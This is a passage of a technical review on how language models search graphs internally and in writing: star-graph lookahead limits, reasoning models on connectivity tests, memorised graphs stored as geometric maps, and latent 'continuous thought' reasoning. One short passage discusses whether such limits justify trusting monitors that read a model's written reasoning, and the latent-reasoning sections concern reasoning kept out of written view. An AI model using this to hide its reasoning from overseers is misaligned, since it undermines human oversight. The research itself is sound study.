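The small transformer started from random weights, and the others were pretrained language models. The small one failed completely at four steps, but even it did better than the star-graph models of Bachmann and Nagarajan, which never beat chance. Giving it 16 or 32 layers, more attention heads or longer vectors did not help it search further ahead.

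Larger models gained more in breadth than in lookahead. Unlike the small transformer, Qwen2.5-7B learned graphs with ten arms of three edges, but both models failed at four steps. The number of nodes was not the obstacle, since GPT-4o solved 31-node stars with ten arms of three edges but failed on 13-node stars with two arms of six edges.

The last column of the table shows that at five steps, GPT-4o learned graphs with three and five arms but not four, while Qwen3-32B learned graphs with four and five arms but not two or three. It is hard to think of a search method for which two arms would be harder than five, so luck in training probably plays a part near the edge of a model's range. More runs might have changed some of these maximum search depths by a step.

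The amount of data might also matter, since GPT-4o had only 100 training graphs for each setting. Xu and colleagues concede that more data could let the models search further ahead, but they doubt it would help much. The models went from perfect accuracy to guessing with one extra step, and the open models failed despite having far more data.

The learning curves have the same two stages in small and large models. First a model learns to name any neighbour of the centre, which brings its accuracy to chance. Then it either jumps to near-perfect accuracy or stays at chance on new graphs. When the small transformer stayed at chance, it went on to memorise its training graphs. On graphs with ten arms, it did not complete the first stage.

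### The figure of seven for GPT-5.4

OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so the researchers tested the March 2026 version without it and with hidden reasoning switched off. Given only instructions, the model beat chance at lookaheads up to five. With three solved examples in the prompt, it beat chance up to seven and failed at eight.

The seven for GPT-5.4 measures what the model could already do without fine-tuning, so it is not directly comparable with the fives in the table. Beating chance also does not mean solving the task reliably. Even with the examples, GPT-5.4's average skill was 0.82 at five steps and 0.63 at six, while fine-tuned GPT-4o was close to 1 on most five-step settings. Xu and colleagues treat seven as a lower bound on what fine-tuning would achieve, since fine-tuning did at least as well as examples in every other model they tried. They could not check this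 for GPT-5.4.

### Searching further than the training graphs

The researchers then tested each model, trained on the hardest setting it had mastered, on arms of 3 to 10 edges without more training. The models were almost perfect on shorter arms, so they had not just learned to count back a fixed number of edges. Most also worked on longer arms. The best models, trained on arms of five edges, still did better than chance on arms of eight. But models trained directly on arms of six, seven or eight edges never did better than chance.

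The mistakes on longer arms show where the method fails. In the star graph from the earlier section, the correct arm runs 40 → 88 → 14 → 36 → 9, with 40 at the centre and 9 as the goal, so the right answer is 88. A model that guesses would sometimes answer 25, the first node of another arm. A model that traces back from 9 but stops too soon would answer 14, which is on the right arm but not next to the centre.

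In 95% of its errors, Qwen2.5-7B found the right arm but did not finish searching along it. These errors explain why some models scored below chance on long arms, since a model that guesses at least names a neighbour of the centre. Models that only guessed did not make these errors, and more capable models made fewer of them. Xu and colleagues suggest that the more capable models learn several methods at once, but they did not test this.

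The small transformer's attention is also consistent with searching backward from the goal. When it solved graphs with three or more arms, attention from the final token concentrated on the edges of the correct arm, starting near the goal and moving toward the centre in later layers. When it failed, attention was spread evenly over all the arms. With two arms, attention was even whether it succeeded or failed. On these graphs, a model can follow either arm and pick the other if the first does not lead to the goal.

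### The same graphs with written steps

As a control, the researchers trained models to write the path backwards before answering. For the graph above, the output would be 9, 36, 14, 88, where the last node is the answer. All four Qwen models became nearly perfect after only about 20 training updates, even on arms of 20 edges, the longest tried. The small transformer also solved most settings, but it failed on graphs with ten arms of 20 edges each.

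So the task itself is easy. But the control both gives the model a new forward pass for each look-up, through writing, and corrects every step in training instead of only the last. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the second change. The control alone cannot show that, but the models that searched eight steps internally after training on five are evidence for it, because they had no written steps.

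The control also doesn't require the model to choose between paths, so it is good evidence that language models can carry out long chains of look-ups in writing, but weak evidence about written search on graphs where the path back branches.

### Discovering a search and carrying it out

Xu and colleagues explain their results by distinguishing between discovering a strategy during training, when the only feedback is on the final answer, and executing it in a forward pass once the model has learned it. A model trained only on six-step graphs may never discover the strategy, because a partly correct chain of look-ups earns no credit. But a model that discovers it on five-step graphs can repeat the same look-up a few more times on longer graphs.

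This would reconcile their ceiling with the results of Saparov and colleagues, whose tiny model searched 20 steps ahead after training on mixed lookaheads. The model could discover a method on the short problems and then only had to repeat it on the long ones.

Later evidence supports this explanation. Huang and colleagues used a curriculum to train Qwen3-0.6B, which has about a fiftieth of the parameters of Qwen3-32B, to a lookahead of 256. Their task was different, but the gap between 5 and 256 is too large for that to matter much. Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (November 2026) also found that a different training signal gave several times more steps in one forward pass on the same star-graph task, in *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* Five steps is therefore a limit on what models learn from answers alone at a single difficulty, not on internal search in general.

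Execution also has limits, as the errors on the right arm show, but the experiments by Xu and colleagues don't show whether the number of layers determines them.

The researchers see this limit as a reason to trust monitoring of a model's written reasoning, since a model that cannot discover a long plan internally has to write it out. This argument applies only when the training data lacks easier versions of the same problem, and much ordinary training data probably includes them.

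### Reasoning models on connectivity problems

Reasoning models are language models trained, mainly through reinforcement learning, to write long reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, October 2025) compares them with ordinary language models on graph search. It pairs DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with V3, the model R1 was built from, and OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 with GPT-4o.

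On the hard part of NLGraph, an older benchmark, the reasoning models o3-mini and R1 found a correct path in 99% and 96% of the graphs, compared with 79% for V3 and 75% for GPT-4o. But these graphs are random and have many edges, so the start and the goal are usually close together. The calculated average lookahead is below about 1.8.

They therefore generated graphs with lookaheads from 2 to 800. The start node had 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches, and there were ten graphs for each combination of lookahead and branch count. Every graph had a path to the goal, and the model had to write out the full path.

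Every model's accuracy fell abruptly to zero as the lookahead increased. V3 and GPT-4o failed first. R1 and o3-mini failed at longer lookaheads, with most of their drop between about 100 and 200. Accuracy dropped at shorter lookaheads when the graphs had more branches. The researchers could afford to run the full o3 on only a few settings. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, it solved 10% of the graphs with two branches and none of the others.

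They also turned the same graphs into logic puzzles, with sentences such as "If someone is appddi, then they are moeodf", and asked only for the next step of the proof. The reasoning models began to fail at much shorter lookaheads, between 10 and 64. Accuracy then settled at about one half with two branches and one quarter with four, as expected from guessing.

Few real questions need this much search. In a graph of facts from Wikidata, about 99% of node pairs have a lookahead of 100 or less. Written proofs come closer to the limit. The researchers used the number of lines in a proof as a stand-in for lookahead. In one collection of mathematical proofs, the median was 16 lines and a quarter had 32 or more.

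### Did the models run out of room?

Critics of an earlier Apple study of reasoning models objected that some of its puzzles needed longer answers than the models could write. Rameshkumar and colleagues checked for this by recording why each response ended. V3 and GPT-4o sometimes hit their length limits, but R1 and o3-mini rarely did. As the lookahead grew, the models' responses got longer and then shorter, whereas a model short of room would have kept writing up to the limit.

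The researchers also tested chain graphs, in which every node has at most one outgoing edge, so the model only has to follow the edges and doesn't need to search. The models did better than on graphs with two branches, but they still failed on long chains, which ran to a depth of 1,536. When the researchers listed the edges in the order of the chain, all the models were nearly perfect. The correct answer is the same length in either order, so its length did not cause the failures.

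They conclude that the limit lies in reasoning ability, but the chain test points to a narrower problem, which is finding the next edge in a long shuffled list. R1, the only reasoning model whose written reasoning they could read, shows the same problem. They examined 20 cases with lookaheads of at least 300 in which R1 wrongly reported no path. In 15 it had overlooked an edge it needed, and in 5 it had missed one of the edges leaving the start. In another 20 cases R1 gave a wrong path, and in 16 of those it had made up an edge.

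After its first mistake, R1 usually took valid steps, but along the wrong branch. Saparov and colleagues' small models also often failed to find the next edge when writing out their search.

In these tests, a longer lookahead also means a longer list of edges. A graph with 16 branches and a lookahead of 100 has at least about 1,600 edges. A model that missed one look-up in a thousand would do well on small graphs but fail on most large ones, even if its search method was correct.

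### Models released in 2026

All the models in that study have been superseded, and scores on GraphWalks, a test of breadth-first search, have since risen. On prompts under 128,000 tokens, the labs' own results, collected by the score tracker AI Stats in *graphwalks bfs lt 128k*, went from 77.3% for o3 in April 2025 to 78.3% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 93% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The tracker doesn't list how far ahead the problems require a model to search.

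Reasoning models still did worse on larger graphs in 2026. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (February 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight reasoning model, on several kinds of graph problem. By the lower of the paper's two scores, the model's average fell from 0.49 on graphs of 31–50 nodes to 0.14 on graphs of 121–160 nodes. The larger GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.74 at 31–50 nodes to 0.38 at 81–120 nodes.

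The most recent test, *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, October 2026), builds graphs from real scientific papers, nearly all too new to have been in the models' training data. An edge links two papers if either cites the other. The prompt averages about 170,000 tokens, with descriptions of the papers and their references scattered among unrelated text such as computer code or essays. The model must say whether a chain of citations connects two papers, or choose which of four papers is connected to a given paper.

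The question depth counts the papers on the path, so a depth of 32 means 31 edges. False trails of the same length lead away from both ends of the path, so neither forward nor backward search can skip the work. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at two depths:

| Model | Released (2026) | Yes/no, depth 8 | Yes/no, depth 32 | Four options, depth 8 | Four options, depth 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
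| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | 100 | 67 | 100 | 81 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July | 82 | 58 | 74 | 46 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 96 | 53 | 100 | 69 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July | 50 | 51 | 66 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February | 89 | 67 | 92 | 65 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February | 71 | 51 | 74 | 62 |
| Guessing | | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

Each figure is based on only 26 to 43 questions, so differences of ten points between models mean little, but the drop with depth is clear. At depths of 16 and 32, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen models answered "no" to almost every yes/no question. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised only one of the 21 connected pairs at depth 32. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the opposite error, answering "yes" for most of the unconnected pairs at that depth.

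Another experiment suggests that the weaker models stop searching early. Tran and Saparov added a fifth option to the multiple-choice questions, "None of these targets is reachable", which was never correct. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell from 68% to 14%, and the smallest Qwen model's fell from 72% to 15%. Both chose the new option in about 85 of 100 questions and wrote roughly half as much. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy stayed at 97%.

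These scores aren't comparable to the lookaheads of around 100 that R1 managed in 2025, because R1 had a bare list of edges, whereas the 2026 models had to find each edge in a reference list buried in a very long text. Tran and Saparov also ran the main tests at low reasoning effort, which makes the models write less before answering. When they repeated some questions at higher effort with three of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna improved from 38% to 48%, using eight times as many output tokens, but Gemini 3.8 Flash and the smallest Qwen model showed no reliable gain. They did not try higher effort with GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger of the two OpenAI models, so its scores may understate what it can do.

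## Does search work differently when the graph is stored in the weights?

It does, at least on star graphs. Transformers that cannot pick the right arm of a small star listed in the prompt can pick the right one from thousands if they memorised the star during training. This is probably because they learn which nodes belong together as they train, so little searching remains when the question arrives.

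### A star learned by heart

When the graph is stored in the weights, the model has to find a path from a prompt that names only the endpoints. *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (2026) calls this extrinsic reasoning and uses "intrinsic reasoning" for cases where the edges are in the prompt.

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, used the set-up to revisit the star-graph puzzle, which Nagarajan had helped to devise. They trained a 12-layer transformer on one giant star. Some training examples gave a node and asked for a neighbour, covering every edge in both directions. Others gave the leaf at the end of an arm and asked for the whole path from the centre. The path examples covered three quarters of the arms, and the researchers tested the model on the rest. The model had seen every edge of a test arm but never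 its path, and the correct first node had never been the first step of any training path.

On star graphs of up to about 50,000 nodes, the models found the unseen paths with up to 100% accuracy. With 10,000 arms, a random guess would be right once in 10,000 tries. The paths were 6 to 10 hops long, counting the centre as the paper does.

The models also succeeded when the path examples trained them to predict only the first node after the centre, which requires choosing an arm. Every arm had the same length, so there were no short arms to learn from, and training and test arms shared no nodes except the centre. By the reasoning that explains the failure with listed edges, the models should have failed here too, because a partly correct chain of look-ups doesn't improve the prediction.

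The models learned the nodes of a path in no particular order, which suggests that they were not tracing back from the leaf. Backward chaining would have led them to learn the nodes nearest the leaf first.

Extra filler tokens before the answer sped up learning, and models needed training on edges in both directions to learn large stars. Models trained only on edges pointing away from the centre struggled even to write the path backwards from the leaf, probably because a transformer that has learned to recall B from A often can't recall A from B.

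### A map instead of a lookup table

Noroozizadeh and colleagues explain the result by contrasting two ways to memorise edges. Let Φ(u) be the vector the model uses for node u. In a lookup table, which they call associative memory, the vectors are arbitrary labels and a separate matrix W records which pairs are linked. The model's score for v as a neighbour of u is then

score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

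which is high only if u and v share an edge. In geometric memory, the vectors carry the structure themselves:

score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

Nodes that are close in the graph get similar vectors, even if they never appeared together in training.

A star with two arms of three edges shows the difference. Call the centre 0, one arm 11, 12, 13 and the other 21, 22, 23. The question is which way to go from 0 to reach 13. With a lookup table, the model must find that 12 comes before 13, then that 11 comes before 12. With a map, each node could have a single number:

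| Node | 13 | 12 | 11 | 0 | 21 | 22 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0 | −0.43 | −0.78 | −0.97 |

These numbers form an eigenvector of A − D, the adjacency matrix minus the matrix of link counts. The model now only has to multiply the number for 13 by the number for each neighbour of the centre. The product is 0.42 for 11 and −0.42 for 21, so the model goes to 11. It would still need only one comparison if the arms were a hundred edges long, though more arms would need longer vectors.

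The model learned that 13 goes with 12 and that 12 goes with 11. Fitting both facts with similar vectors also puts 13 near 11, even though no training example linked the two.

In the trained models, a leaf's vector was closer to the first node of its own arm than to the first nodes of other arms. This held even when the researchers trained a model only on edges, with no path examples. When they then trained such a model on path-finding, it reached high accuracy on unseen arms but usually lost that accuracy soon afterwards.

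They also froze the vectors at their random starting values, so the model could still build a lookup table but not a map in its embeddings. It failed to learn path-finding even after 50,000 passes through the data. This is the best evidence that the map matters, but they call it preliminary. They did not test whether moving a leaf's vector to another arm changed the model's answer accordingly.

The model did worse on a harder graph, where every node beyond the centre had two children and the model had to choose a branch at each step. It still beat chance, but did much worse when the test paths lay in branches that contained no training paths.

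### Why does a map form?

Noroozizadeh and colleagues don't know why the networks form a map instead of a lookup table, but they ruled out several obvious answers. Training on paths isn't necessary, because the map forms from edges alone. The networks also have room for a table, at least on small graphs, where they memorised every edge with their vectors frozen. A table is also easier to find. In a wide network on a tiny star, it formed in two training steps, while the map took about 100. The map isn't much more compact, because a star has almost as many edges as nodes. They estimate that the table is at most twice as complex.

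Their partial explanation comes from a simpler network that has only node vectors and no matrix W. When trained on edges, it kept only the leading eigenvectors of the graph, which describe the graph's overall layout, even when its vectors were long enough to keep everything. Transformers formed similar but messier maps, which the researchers suspect are mixtures of a map and a table. The simple network can't show why a map forms instead of a table, because it can't store an ordinary table.

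Networks don't always learn a map. On a ring of 15 nodes, a small network with large initial vectors and a low learning rate learned a pure lookup table. With a higher learning rate or a penalty on large weights, it learned a map instead.

### What a model learns from paths alone

In *ALPINE*, an earlier study, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) found that transformers could not combine what they had memorised. They trained the models on paths through a fixed directed graph of 100 to 500 nodes. Each example gave a start, a target and a path between them. They then tested the models on new pairs of endpoints.

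They proved that one layer with one attention head is enough for this task if the vectors are about as long as the number of nodes. The model needs two tables, one listing the edges and the other listing which nodes can reach each target. To choose the next node k, it adds two scores:

score(k) = M(current node, k) + V(target, k)

Here M should be high if an edge leads from the current node to k, and V should be high if k can reach the target. Their analysis of a simplified model shows that training fills in M correctly for edges in the training data, but fills in V only for nodes that came after the start node on a training path to that target.

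Suppose the training paths include 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 and 4 → 5 → 6, and another edge leads from 1 to a dead end, 7. A person could work out that 1 reaches 6 through 2. The model's list for target 6 contains only 5 and 6, so nothing favours 2 over 7. Each time 6 is the target, training also lowers the scores of nodes that have never appeared on a path to 6, including 2.

The trained transformers behaved much as predicted. Their weights separated edges from non-edges but gave the reachable pairs missing from the training paths about the same scores as unreachable ones. Accuracy fell sharply on pairs that required joining several training paths, and this drop persisted even with six layers and six heads.

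Wang and colleagues suggest more varied training paths, a different training objective or a changed architecture. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) tries a different objective on the same task, training the model to predict several upcoming tokens at once. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that the ALPINE models failed because they trained only on paths and never on individual edges. That is plausible, since edge examples were enough to produce a map of the star. But stars are also much simpler graphs, and neither group tested the idea by adding edge examples to ALPINE's training data.

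### Grids, chains and yes-or-no answers

*Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* also keeps the graph out of the prompt. Instead of an edge or a path, each training example gives two nodes and whether a path leads from the first to the second. The model therefore sees the answers for most distant pairs and has to predict a few that the researchers held back.

Telling whether one node can reach another is easy if the model can assign the nodes suitable positions. On a two-dimensional grid whose edges run only east and north, one node can reach another if neither coordinate has to decrease. So (0,0) can reach (1,2), but (2,1) cannot reach (1,2) because its first coordinate would have to decrease. Four-layer transformers learned a 100-node grid almost perfectly, and lengthening their node vectors from 32 numbers to as many as 1,024 improved the results. On ten separate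 chains of ten nodes, accuracy was about 80%, and longer vectors did not help.

Graph size made more difference. With ten chains, accuracy was about 60% for 50 nodes but close to 100% for 200 nodes or more.

By the researchers' own definition of a grid, a simple two-dimensional layout can show which nodes in a set of chains are connected. This contradicts their view that chains are hard because no simple low-dimensional layout does so. For example, one chain can sit at (0,3), (1,4), (2,5) and another at (3,0), (4,1), (5,2). Within a chain both coordinates increase, and between nodes in different chains one coordinate rises while the other falls, so the grid rule gives the right answer for every pair. The same approach works for any number of chains in two dimensions.

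The shortage of examples is a better explanation. A 10 by 10 grid has 2,925 connected pairs, while ten chains of ten nodes have 450. Longer chains give each node more connected partners to learn from, which fits the jump in accuracy on larger graphs. On this explanation, larger graphs were easier here because they came with more answers to learn from. When the edges are in the prompt, a larger graph only adds places to go wrong.

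### How much can a model work out in advance?

Storing answers in node vectors gets expensive when there are many possible questions. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, worked out the cost for questions such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?". These are paths through a graph of N people, with R kinds of relation and k steps in the question. The question names each step, so there is no branch to choose, but the model still has to follow the path. They constructed three solutions:

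| Method | Layers | Vector length grows with | Width of the feed-forward part grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one fact per layer | k | k + log N + log R | N × R |
| Store all answers in the vectors | k | Rᵏ × log N + k | Rᵏ × log N |
| Write each intermediate answer | 1 | R × log N + k | R × log N |

The feed-forward part of a layer works on each token separately. With ten relations and four steps, a model that stores every answer must keep 10,000 per person. A model that writes the steps out needs to keep only ten, because each name it writes brings that person's stored facts into the next forward pass. They also proved that a model answering without written steps must use more resources in one of these ways, although their bound is loose for vectors of medium length.

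The facts in this analysis are random, which is the worst case. A star takes far less storage because each node has only one way back to the centre, and every path question about an arm has the same first step. That may be why memorised stars look easy even though *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) describes multi-step questions over memorised facts as difficult for ordinary transformers to learn.

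Ravfogel and colleagues also tested where a trained model stores its facts. They trained a one-layer transformer on single-step facts about 4,096 subjects. They then rewrote the subjects' vectors to encode a new set of invented facts and kept the rest of the network frozen. The model answered many questions about the new facts correctly. In that model, the vectors stored the facts, and the rest of the network had learned to select the fact needed to answer each question.

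### Is reading a map a form of search?

A model that finds an arm by comparing two vectors doesn't explore alternatives or follow edges when it answers. Training had already combined the edges into paths over many steps. Cohen and colleagues' two-layer transformers may also compare distances on a map, but they had to build the map from the listed edges within the forward pass. That is much closer to search, because the model starts the work only after it receives the graph.

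Accuracy on a fixed graph can't show whether a model uses a map or a chain of internal look-ups. The number of layers can't show this here either, because the 12-layer models had enough layers to trace back one edge at a time on every star tested. Stars with arms much longer than 12 edges would be more informative.

A sharper test would change an edge after training. In the two-arm star, suppose node 12 moves from 11 to 21, so the path to 13 now runs through 21. A model that looks up edges needs only the new fact to trace 13 to 12 to 21 and answer correctly. A model that relies on a geometric map still places 13 close to 11, and will keep choosing 11 until further training moves the vectors of both 12 and 13. Noroozizadeh and colleagues did not run this test, but they expect geometric memory to make facts harder to edit.

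*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) trained a two-layer transformer on 2,048 entities arranged in three different rings, with facts such as which entity lies two places clockwise from another. The model's activations took on the shape of the rings. Using a standard editing method to change a single fact in the weights distorted the rings and damaged the model's recall of other facts and its ability to combine them. The damage was greater the farther the edit moved an entity along the ring.

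If the weights stored the graph as a table of separate facts, a long move should do no more damage than a short one, so this result favours a map. It is less clear how much of the damage comes from the editing method, which changes the weights directly and may disturb facts that ordinary training on the new edge would leave alone.

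## Can written search be moved inside the model?

Written search can be partly moved inside the model. A transformer can learn to skip steps that it would otherwise write, or to pass them on as activations instead of words. Internally, it often does a shorter search or makes a guess learned from training. The clearest cases of a whole search moving inside come from small models trained from scratch on a single task.

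### One long search or many short answers

The potential gain from moving written search inside the model depends on how much writing the search out helps. In Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown experiments, the model trained on search traces had many attempts at each problem, while the model trained only on solutions had one. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) removed that advantage by giving both kinds of model the same amount of computation.

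They trained small transformers from scratch on Countdown and on hard Sudoku. The trace-trained models learned from runs of a depth-first search. That search had solved 57% of the 500,000 Countdown problems and 98% of the Sudoku boards. The solution-only models learned from the same runs, cut down to the moves that led to a solution. At test time, a trace-trained model wrote one search of up to 4,096 tokens. A solution-only model wrote many separate answers and passed if any of them was right.

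Long traces take a lot of computation because every new token attends to all the earlier ones. By the paper's formula, one 4,096-token trace takes the Countdown model about as much computation as eleven 512-token answers, although it is only eight times as long as one of them.

With equal compute, the solution-only model did better on Countdown at every budget, while the trace-trained model did better on Sudoku. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the number of moves in a solution. A Countdown solution has three, so a trained guess has a fair chance of being right. A hard Sudoku board has 50–60 empty cells, and one wrong digit makes the answer wrong.

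One test of this joined two Countdown problems into one, so the player had to reach a first target and then a second. The solution-only model's lead shrank, and in some cases that model fell behind. On Sudoku boards with ten more cells filled in, the trace-trained model's lead shrank at 38 million parameters, but the results at 17 million were unclear. Each test had only 200 problems, so small gaps are weak evidence.

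The Countdown model also learned a mediocre search from the traces. It tended to make many mistakes on the same problems as the depth-first program. Increasing its size from 3 million to 144 million parameters did not help, while the solution-only model kept improving as it grew. On Sudoku, where the program solved nearly every puzzle, larger trace-trained models did improve.

Sampling many answers works only if there is a way to pick out the right one. In Countdown and Sudoku, checking an answer is trivial. Without that check, choosing the Countdown model's most common answer worked about as well as a single attempt.

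### Leaving out the last step

Qin and colleagues also suspected that traces made the Countdown model write down things it could compute internally. They retrained it on traces without the last step, in which the search tries each operation on the final two numbers. The model therefore had to work out internally whether those numbers could make the target.

The new model did about as well as the solution-only one. At the largest budget it solved 124 of the 200 problems, up from the original model's 102. The paper's table shows that it gained 41 problems and lost 19, although the paper describes the problems it solved as a superset of those the original solved. Some of the gain may come from shorter traces, which fit more branches into 4,096 tokens. Still, the new model did one level of the search internally and wrote out the rest. Ma and Sojoudi's deeper transformers, which check a few edges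 ahead before each written move, are the theoretical counterpart.

Reinforcement learning changed the two original Countdown models in different ways. The trace-trained model rose to nearly 70% at full length, well above the program it had learned from, although it practised only on problems it had already seen. Its mistakes also became less like the program's. The solution-only model learned to solve 82 of the 200 problems with its first answer, where it had previously needed up to 64 samples. But its answers had become so alike that further samples hardly helped.

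### Dropping parts of the trace

Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Dualformer*, removed far more. They started from Lehnert and colleagues' A\* traces and, each time a training example came up, chose at random how much of its trace to keep:

- the complete trace
- the trace without its "close" lines
- the same, also without the costs g and h
- the same, also without a random 30% of the "create" lines
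- no trace, only the path

During training on mazes, the complete trace appeared 45% of the time and the path alone 5%. The resulting model, Dualformer, writes a trace if its output begins with the token "create" and goes straight to the path if it begins with "plan". Without these tokens, it can produce either kind of output, and it writes a trace more often on larger mazes and mazes with more walls.

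The table shows the results on new 30-by-30 mazes. All the models had 15 million parameters, and a maze counted as solved if at least one of 64 samples was an optimal path.

| Model | Average trace (tokens) | Optimal path found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Solution-only | none | 30.0 |
| Dualformer, told to skip the trace | none | 80.0 |
| Dualformer, free to choose | 617 | 96.6 |
| Dualformer, told to write a trace | 854 | 97.6 |
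| Trained on complete and partial traces, never bare paths | 759 | 96.8 |
| Trained on complete traces only | 1,538 | 93.3 |

So partial traces cost nothing in accuracy and halved the writing. In Sokoban, Dualformer's traces averaged 1,482 tokens, against 3,283 for Searchformer after its three rounds of shortening, with the same share of optimal plans. (Dualformer's Sokoban scores without a trace can't be right as printed, because it solves more puzzles optimally than it solves at all.)

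The jump from 30% to 80% without any trace is the more surprising result. More varied guesses don't explain it, because Dualformer also did better on a score that averages over single samples. It reached 0.91 and the solution-only model reached 0.50, where 1 means that every path is optimal. Training on traces therefore improved the answers the model gives without writing one.

The partial traces explain part of Dualformer's success. When Su and colleagues trained models only on complete traces and bare paths, none of the mixtures they tried matched Dualformer in either mode. A plausible reason is that when a trace has gaps, the model has to fill in a few steps internally, which is easier than filling in all of them. Easier versions of the task also made training succeed on star graphs, where it had otherwise failed.

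This doesn't mean that Dualformer runs A\* internally. The "close" lines and the costs record which node A\* chose and why, so without them nobody can tell from the trace whether the model still chooses nodes the same way. Dualformer also doesn't generalize as an algorithm would. Su and colleagues trained a version on 20 by 20 mazes in which 30–50% of the cells were walls. When it wrote traces, it found optimal paths in at least 97% of such mazes. It found no optimal paths in 50 mazes with 10% walls or in 50 with 20% walls, although these are easier for A\*.

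### Thoughts as vectors

Another way to move written search inside the model is to keep the extra forward passes but not write the intermediate steps as words. Coconut ("chain of continuous thought") feeds the last layer's output vector back in as the next input, without turning it into a token. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar et al., 2024) calls each such vector a continuous thought.

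They trained the language model GPT-2 to do this in stages, starting with fully written reasoning. In later stages, continuous thoughts replaced the first written step, then the first two, and so on until no written steps remained before the answer. The training objective did not specify what a thought should contain, only that it should help predict the text that followed.

To test it, they built ProsQA, a set of graph problems written as logic puzzles. For example, given that Rex is a dax, that daxes are wugs and zugs, and that wugs are blickets, the model must say whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. Each fact is an edge in the graph, and the wrong branches don't lead to the answer. The problems need up to six steps.

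| Training method | Correct on ProsQA (%) |
|---|---|
| Written steps | 77.5 |
| Answer only | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 97.0 |
| Same stages, with a fixed "pause" token in place of each thought | 96.6 |
| Same stages, with nothing in place of the removed steps | 95.5 |
| Continuous thoughts from the start, without the stages | 76.1 |

The written steps contain only the correct path, so that model faces the same problem as the star-graph models. Coconut avoids this problem, but so do the two versions that feed no vectors back. The gradual removal of written steps accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and the continuous thoughts added at most one or two percentage points. The thoughts made a larger difference on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy was 34.1% with them and 21.6% with nothing in their place.

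Hao and colleagues nevertheless saw signs of breadth-first search in the model's thoughts. They made the model switch to words after one or two thoughts and measured the probability of each concept it might name next. In one puzzle, Alex belongs to four categories. After one thought, the model spread its probability over all four, giving the most likely one 0.33. After two, it gave 0.87 to a concept reached through a different category, so it had not committed to its first favourite.

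### How one vector can hold a search frontier

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that continuous thoughts can carry out such a search. Their task gives a directed graph, a start and two candidate nodes, exactly one of which is reachable. In their construction, the thought after c steps is the sum of the vectors of all nodes within c steps of the start, rescaled to length one:

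t_c = (1/√|V_c|) Σ u_v, summed over the nodes v in V_c

Here V_c is the set of those nodes and u_v is the vector for node v. Suppose the search in the eight-corner town starts at C, and the candidates are G and B:

| Thought | Corners in the vector | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| Start | C | 1 |
| 1 | C, D, F | 0.58 |
| 2 | C, D, E, F, G | 0.45 |

Two layers are enough for each step. The first copies the two ends of every street into one token's vector. In the second, the current thought attends to every street that begins at a corner it contains, and adds the corners where those streets end. The feed-forward part then removes faint noise and makes the weights equal again. The model answers with the candidate that is present in the last thought, which is G rather than B.

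The number of thoughts needed is the graph's diameter, D. Zhu and colleagues compare this with about n² written steps for a graph of n nodes, the best result they knew of for transformers with a fixed number of layers. Ma and Sojoudi's two-layer model has since narrowed the gap by writing out a depth-first search with fewer than 2n moves. The vectors also have to be long enough to keep every node distinct.

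Trained models partly match the construction. A two-layer transformer trained from scratch with continuous thoughts was almost perfect on ProsQA problems of three or four steps, while a 12-layer model with written steps reached 83%. But the written steps again contained only the correct path, so the comparison doesn't show that continuous thoughts work better than a written search.

The two-layer model's frontier was also uneven, and its computation looked like a breadth-first search that narrowed as it went. At the first step, edges leading out of nodes already reached got about 50 times as much attention as the others. By the fourth step, the ratio was about 2.4, and edges on the correct path got several times more attention than the average edge out of a reached node.

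### Removing the thoughts

In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) tested whether models need their thoughts by removing them. Accuracy on ProsQA fell by at most one point for GPT-2 and three other pretrained models fine-tuned with Coconut. The final answer was already the leading concept at the first thought and remained so in later thoughts, whereas a model that wrote out its steps named the intermediate concepts before the answer. The fine-tuned models apparently found the answer while reading the question and then carried it through the thoughts unchanged.

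By contrast, a two-layer model trained from scratch fell from 94.5% to 13.8% accuracy without its thoughts. Picking either candidate at random would give 50%, so removing the thoughts probably put the model in a state that never occurred in training, and the drop exaggerates how much of the search happened in the thoughts. But Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also found the correct next node and competing candidates together in the intermediate thoughts, as the theory predicts.

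The length of the vectors mattered more than the number of layers. With about 15 million parameters, a two-layer model with long vectors scored 96.0%, while a 12-layer model with shorter ones scored 72.4%. The thoughts contributed only 2.4 points of the 12-layer model's score. No model with vectors of 64 numbers or fewer scored above 69%, however many layers it had. This is expected if a single vector has to hold the whole frontier.

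*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) applies a related control to Coconut. The control keeps the thought positions and the staged training, but fills the positions with learned vectors that carry no information forward. A pattern that still appears with this control can't be evidence that the thoughts carry a search from one step to the next.

### Changing an answer between loops

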